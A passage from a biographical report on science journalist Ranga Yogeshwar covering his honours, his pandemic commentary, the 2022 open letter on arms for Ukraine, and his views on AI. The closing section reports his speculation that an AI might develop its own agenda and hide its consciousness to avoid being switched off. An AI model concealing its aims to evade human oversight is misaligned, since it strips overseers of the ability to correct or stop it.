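| Order of Merit of the Federal Republic of Germany | Unknown | Unknown |
| Order of Merit of North Rhine-Westphalia | Unknown | Unknown |
| Order of Merit of the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg | Unknown | Unknown |
| Name of asteroid 20522 | Unknown (discovered 1999) | Unknown |

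The Wuppertal doctorate is the better documented of the two. His English CV and Deutsche Telekom give the same year and subject for it. Engineers rather than physicists awarded it, perhaps because their department also covered media technology. The Koblenz-Landau doctorate, which only Digital X mentions, may well be more recent, since the German CV includes the 2017 book but not this doctorate. Checking would mean asking a successor institution, because the University of Koblenz-Landau split up at the start of 2023.

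The wording of the Fukushima award is Deutsche Telekom's, and may or may not be the jury's. It fits Yogeshwar's own view that he had stayed calm while others became hysterical. The award shows the television industry's respect for him and is not a scientific assessment of what he told viewers. ARD, which broadcast his Fukushima special, was one of the award's founders.

His three orders of merit come from Germany, a German state and Luxembourg. The two national orders have several grades, and his CV does not specify which he holds.

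The asteroid named after Yogeshwar was discovered in 1999 but may have received his name years later. An asteroid gets a permanent number only after astronomers have observed it long enough to establish its orbit. The discoverer may then propose a name, and a committee of the International Astronomical Union decides. The name does not imply that Yogeshwar did any research on the asteroid.

The total number of his awards is his own count, and it varies between biographies. His English CV has "over 50 media-prizes", while Kiepenheuer & Witsch gives more than 50 honours and prizes of all kinds. His German CV gives more than 60 professional prizes, apparently excluding the Wuppertal doctorate and the orders, which it lists separately. Digital X also gives more than 60, but includes the doctorates, the orders and his adjunct professorship. The higher figures may be more recent. These biographies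 identify only about ten honours between them, and without a full list nobody can tell how many of the others were major prizes, or how many went to a whole programme team.

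## Current public role and views on AI: what interviews and public statements show

Since he left Quarks at the end of 2018, Yogeshwar has appeared mostly as a commentator. In 2021 Sonnenberg described him as a talk-show guest and lecturer with his own YouTube channel. In September 2026 he spoke about AI at DigitalXchange, a conference at the university of applied sciences in Gummersbach, east of Cologne. Weitzdoerfer reported in *„DigitalXchange“-Konferenz* that Yogeshwar explained why people cannot avoid AI.

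He is also an adjunct professor at the Centre for Ethics and Responsibility of Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, in Sankt Augustin near Bonn. Adjunct professors normally have a main job elsewhere and teach part-time or lecture occasionally. The university does not give a start date or list his duties, so it is unclear how much he does there. An ethics centre suits him because he has long been more interested in how technology affects people than in building it.

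London Speaker Bureau advertises Yogeshwar as an "Expert on AI" and lists ChatGPT among his topics. Its CV for him covers physics, laboratories and journalism, but no research on AI. An agency can reasonably call him an expert if he knows the subject well enough to explain it to an audience, though a university would expect papers he had written or systems he had built. His long experience of reporting on technology makes him a good guide to the public debate about AI, but not an authority on how a particular model works.

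According to the agency's CV, Yogeshwar headed WDR's science television from 2001 to 2005, so he stopped running the department well before he left the broadcaster's staff. The CV also lists an honorary doctorate from Koblenz-Landau, awarded in June 2019.

Deutsche Telekom's *Digital X brings the future of AI to Cologne* lists Julian Yogeshwar as a speaker on AI in small and medium-sized companies. He is a different person from Ranga Yogeshwar, who has also spoken at Digital X.

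### Questioning scientists during the pandemic

During the pandemic, Yogeshwar again explained an invisible danger to worried viewers, as he had first done after Chernobyl. Sonnenberg asked him in 2021 how he differed from a virologist when he explained mRNA vaccines. He answered that a virologist knows far more of the details, but that he could probably explain the basic principles better than many virologists because he had practised. He added that explaining is only half the job. He argued that journalists are not the mouthpiece of science and must also confront scientists with critical questions.

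Yogeshwar thinks research organisations often want the public to accept science rather than understand it. He said they care about their funding and would like to be left alone once they have it, though he admitted he was being a little mean.

When Sonnenberg asked who would criticise research funders, Yogeshwar brought up a dispute from the previous summer. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, had asked the comedian Dieter Nuhr to contribute to a campaign, deleted his statement after protests online, and then restored it. Yogeshwar said he had advised behind the scenes and brought the two sides together. That may well have helped, but it is an awkward role for someone who wants journalists to keep their distance from science, because he could hardly have then reported on the dispute as an outsider.

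He also described a WDR special during which news arrived that a few very old people, who may already have been seriously ill, had died soon after vaccination. He said such news works like a magnifying glass, giving great emotional weight to something statistically almost irrelevant, and that a journalist has to anticipate this effect. Mortality rates support his point, since about one in ten Germans over 80 dies each year. Among a million newly vaccinated people of that age, roughly 270 would therefore die on an average day even if the vaccine were harmless.

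But small numbers can matter. In March 2021 Germany suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine after doctors reported a handful of rare blood clots in the brain, and the link to the vaccine turned out to be real. A journalist therefore needs to know whether more people than usual have died or fallen ill before calming or alarming viewers.

Yogeshwar refused to debate Sucharit Bhakdi, a retired microbiologist who had co-written a bestseller that called the pandemic a false alarm. The Austrian channel Servus TV invited Yogeshwar to a discussion with him, and somebody at ARD later made a similar request. He turned both down because he considered the scientific basis of Bhakdi's position thoroughly doubtful and Bhakdi a complete outsider. A debate with one guest on each side would have made a fringe view seem to have as much scientific support as the opposing view.

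Sonnenberg objected that many people wanted such a debate. A refusal leaves a popular book unanswered on that programme, and its readers may think the refusal shows fear. Journalists can avoid both problems by checking the book's claims one by one, without holding a debate. Sonnenberg also pointed out that serious scientists, such as Hendrik Streeck and Klaus Stöhr, criticised Germany's pandemic strategy too. Yogeshwar replied that scientists can be vain, and that virologists who suddenly find themselves beside the chancellor know nothing about how politics works. His reply may explain some of the quarrels, but it does not address the criticism of the strategy.

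### A divided public

Yogeshwar told Sonnenberg that Germany had three television channels when he started. Now algorithms choose what each user of a social network sees, so two people may get completely different information. He thinks this has left society without a place where everyone can argue about the same things, and he fears a country of small "islands of belief" whose people no longer talk to each other.

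He had been more hopeful in his 2018 interview with WDR. He compared the internet to a newly discovered continent, where companies were staking claims and collecting data with the ruthlessness of the Spanish and Portuguese in the Americas. He expected new rules and conventions to civilise it within a few years.

He offered no measurements for his later, more pessimistic view. Researchers who track what people read have generally found that most still see news from several sources and only a minority live in anything like a sealed bubble. The old shared public also had faults, because when there were three channels, a few editors decided who could speak. By his own account, Yogeshwar was one of the first dark-skinned people they let on air.

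Yogeshwar said individuals matter so much in this divided public because most people rarely have a scientific question, and when they do, they want to know what somebody they trust thinks. He had recently presented two YouTube events for the Futurium, a Berlin museum about the future, and said they drew more viewers than all the museum's other appearances combined. Such trust can also give a presenter influence on questions that have little to do with science.

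### The open letter on arms for Ukraine

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Yogeshwar signed an appeal against sending Ukraine more heavy weapons. Alice Schwarzer, the founder of the feminist magazine EMMA, started the appeal. EMMA's *Open Letter to Chancellor Olaf Scholz* lists Yogeshwar among the first signatories as a science journalist. Jedicke (2022), in *Open letter on arms deliveries draws criticism*, counted 28 initial signatories from German cultural life. Yogeshwar was one of the better-known names, and The Nomad Today's *Open letter to Scholz warns weapons deliveries could cause WWIII* singled him out as one of three people in its introduction.

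In the German text, *Offener Brief an den Bundeskanzler*, the signatories praised Scholz for having weighed the risk of a third world war. They urged him to return to his earlier caution, send no more heavy weapons "directly or indirectly", and work for a ceasefire and a compromise that both sides could accept. They condemned the invasion as a breach of international law and accepted a duty to resist aggression. But they argued that this duty has limits, because no government may accept a clear risk of nuclear war and because the suffering of Ukrainian civilians at some point becomes disproportionate, even when resistance is justified.

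The letter caused a fierce argument, especially on social media. Opponents published a rival letter to Scholz, which the Berlin think tank LibMod presented to the press on 4 May (*Ukraine’s cause is our cause, too!*, 2022). They argued that Ukraine could negotiate a settlement short of surrender only if it could defend itself, and that concessions to a nuclear threat would encourage further Russian military adventures. Many critics also objected to Germans deciding from a safe distance how much suffering Ukrainians should accept.

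The criminal law professor Elisa Hoven, who also signed the appeal, defended it in *Nicht jeder Skeptiker ist ein Putin-Versteher* ("Not Every Sceptic Is a Putin Sympathiser"). She wrote that almost half of Germans opposed sending heavy weapons and that the media did not reflect this, and she argued that no end justifies every means. Her first point is a good reason to hear the sceptics, but it is not evidence that they were right.

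The two camps disagreed mainly about how Russia would react. Germany sent heavy howitzers that summer and battle tanks in 2023, and no world war followed. This counts against the letter's warning, but not decisively, because the risk may still have been real. The demand for a compromise was weaker, since the letter did not explain why Russia would accept one while expecting to win.

Yogeshwar's reasons for signing are unclear. He may have thought about the nuclear danger as a physicist, but physics can't be used to predict when a government would use a warhead, only to describe what the warhead does, so he had no more authority on the question of use than the actors and musicians who signed with him.

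### The 2019 films about AI

When Yogeshwar left *Quarks*, he was making a two-part film about AI with the journalist Tilman Wolff. It was due on Das Erste in spring 2019, but the date it was shown is uncertain. The distributor Autentic lists a 45-minute version as *Generation Algorithm* (2019) and gives the original title as *Der große Umbruch* ("The Great Upheaval"). DW, Germany's international broadcaster, released an English version, *The great leap forward*, on 26 September 2019.

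In that film Yogeshwar travels to research centres in Europe, the United States and China. He looks at algorithms that detect cancer and Parkinson's disease, and at others that help decide who gets a loan or insurance. People often cannot follow how such a system reached its decision, so it is hard for an applicant to challenge a refusal.

The film also covers Rongcheng, a Chinese city with a "social credit system" that scores residents' behaviour. DW describes the system as AI-supported, but much of it relied on officials and local volunteers who recorded good and bad deeds by hand, so it is a better example of surveillance than of AI.

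A companion film by Wolff and Yogeshwar, probably the second part, covers fake news, robots, autonomous weapons and the question of when society should limit the technology. Convincing fake sound and video have since become common and cheap to make, so the film's warning about them has held up well.

That year, Yogeshwar raised a more specific problem in a keynote on AI at the German radiology congress and in *Die Daten sind das Programm* ("The Data Are the Program"), an interview for the German Radiological Society (DRG). Two doctors normally examine each image in breast cancer screening, and the interviewer asked what would happen if AI replaced one of them. Yogeshwar asked who would decide if the algorithm detected a malignant tumour and an experienced doctor did not, and who would be responsible if the doctor overruled the machine and was wrong. He said society had to negotiate this clearly,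 but proposed no rule. He also worried that people without medical training were building the systems, while most radiologists did not understand them in detail.

Swedish radiologists later tested a similar arrangement in the MASAI trial, with more than 100,000 women. AI sorted the images by risk, and usually only one doctor read those with a low score. The doctors found more cancers while doing 44 per cent less reading. The trial shows that the arrangement can work, but because doctors still made the final decision, it does not settle who should be liable when the arrangement fails.

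### From NETtalk to ChatGPT

Yogeshwar set out his later views in *We Will Start to Organize our Everyday Lives More Effectively Using AI* (2024), an interview for NIM Insights, the magazine of a market research institute in Nuremberg. He had given a talk there called "Emil's World", named after his grandson, who was born in 2020. He said the birth had turned the future from a mental exercise into something a particular person would live through.

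Yogeshwar said his interest in neural networks began in the early 1990s, when he raised the subject on an advisory board of North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry. He is the only source for this, but it is plausible. He remembered being impressed by NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and predicted the sound of the middle one. At first its predictions were almost random, so the speech was babble. After each mistake, the program slightly adjusted the strengths of the network's connections, and the speech gradually became intelligible.

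Yogeshwar said his "real wake-up call" came in 2017 with *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper in which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the Transformer. Older language networks mostly processed a sentence one word at a time, whereas a Transformer compares all the words with one another and calculates how much each should affect the meaning of the rest. In "the pump failed because it was old", for example, it can link "it" to "pump". Computers can make these comparisons in parallel, so engineers could later train much larger Transformers, including the models behind ChatGPT, on far more text.

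Yogeshwar also said, wrongly, that a machine had written the paper's abstract. The researchers had trained their model mainly to translate from English into German and French, and it could not have summarised a research paper. They listed what each of the eight contributed in a note, and credited no text to a machine. He may have been thinking of a later demonstration. The error does little harm to his argument, because the paper was a turning point, but few AI researchers would have made that mistake.

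### Is AI neutral?

When NIM Insights asked about the greatest dangers of AI, Yogeshwar said it is in principle "a neutral system" that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands, such as those of criminals or of states that might use it in cyberattacks or wars. In his next answer, he said that in the most extreme scenario AI might one day treat people as people treat farm animals, and he wondered whether it could develop an agenda of its own.

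These two views are in tension. If AI is a neutral tool, the danger comes from its users, and society can respond by controlling access and punishing misuse. But an AI with its own agenda could be dangerous even if every user meant well. Yogeshwar could reconcile the two views by saying that AI is neutral now and may not remain so, but he did not say this.

Even where there is no agenda, "neutral" is a poor description of AI. A bank's model that learns from unfair past decisions may repeat them, whoever operates it. If the data are the program, as the title of his radiology interview has it, whoever chooses the data shapes what the system does. His own example of a shopping assistant also counts against him. He said that users would "fire" an assistant that recommended a worse or more expensive washing machine than their friends had bought, and might pay for one that gave impartial advice,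 which they would only need to do if AI were not impartial by default.

Yogeshwar hoped that new companies would offer such advice, because he thought the technology monopolies were ending and the US might break up Google. So far this looks too optimistic, as a US judge declined in 2025 to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Yogeshwar was also sceptical that European companies could compete, since only the giants could afford to train large models. But the Paris company Mistral was already training its own in 2024, with much less money than they had.

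His concern about self-reinforcement has held up better. He argued that AI is the first technology that can influence its own development, with potentially explosive effects. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research.

Yogeshwar said humans must keep control of AI and be able to pull the plug, although he conceded that control already seemed almost illusory. He pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to let a person oversee and stop those systems. This works well when a machine is visibly malfunctioning, but less well against the AI he imagined next, which would hide its consciousness for as long as possible so that people kept "feeding" it. People would see no reason to stop a system that seemed to be behaving well. A capable AI could also pursue a harmful goal without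 being conscious, just as a chess program pursues victory without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything.

He was not gloomy about AI overall. He mentioned its use in finding an antibiotic against resistant bacteria, in improving diagnosis, and in software that coordinates a home's solar panels, heat pump and car charger to save energy. His main advice was to try the tools "with open eyes and without fear", because many people who dismiss AI know nothing about it. He called his attitude "reflective progress", meaning being open to new things and thinking about them.

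The advice is good for everyday uses. In one of his examples, somebody photographs a broken heating pump and asks an AI what is wrong. If the answer is bad, the owner soon knows because the house stays cold. But a loan applicant rejected by an algorithm can experiment with ChatGPT for weeks without learning whether the bank's decision was fair.
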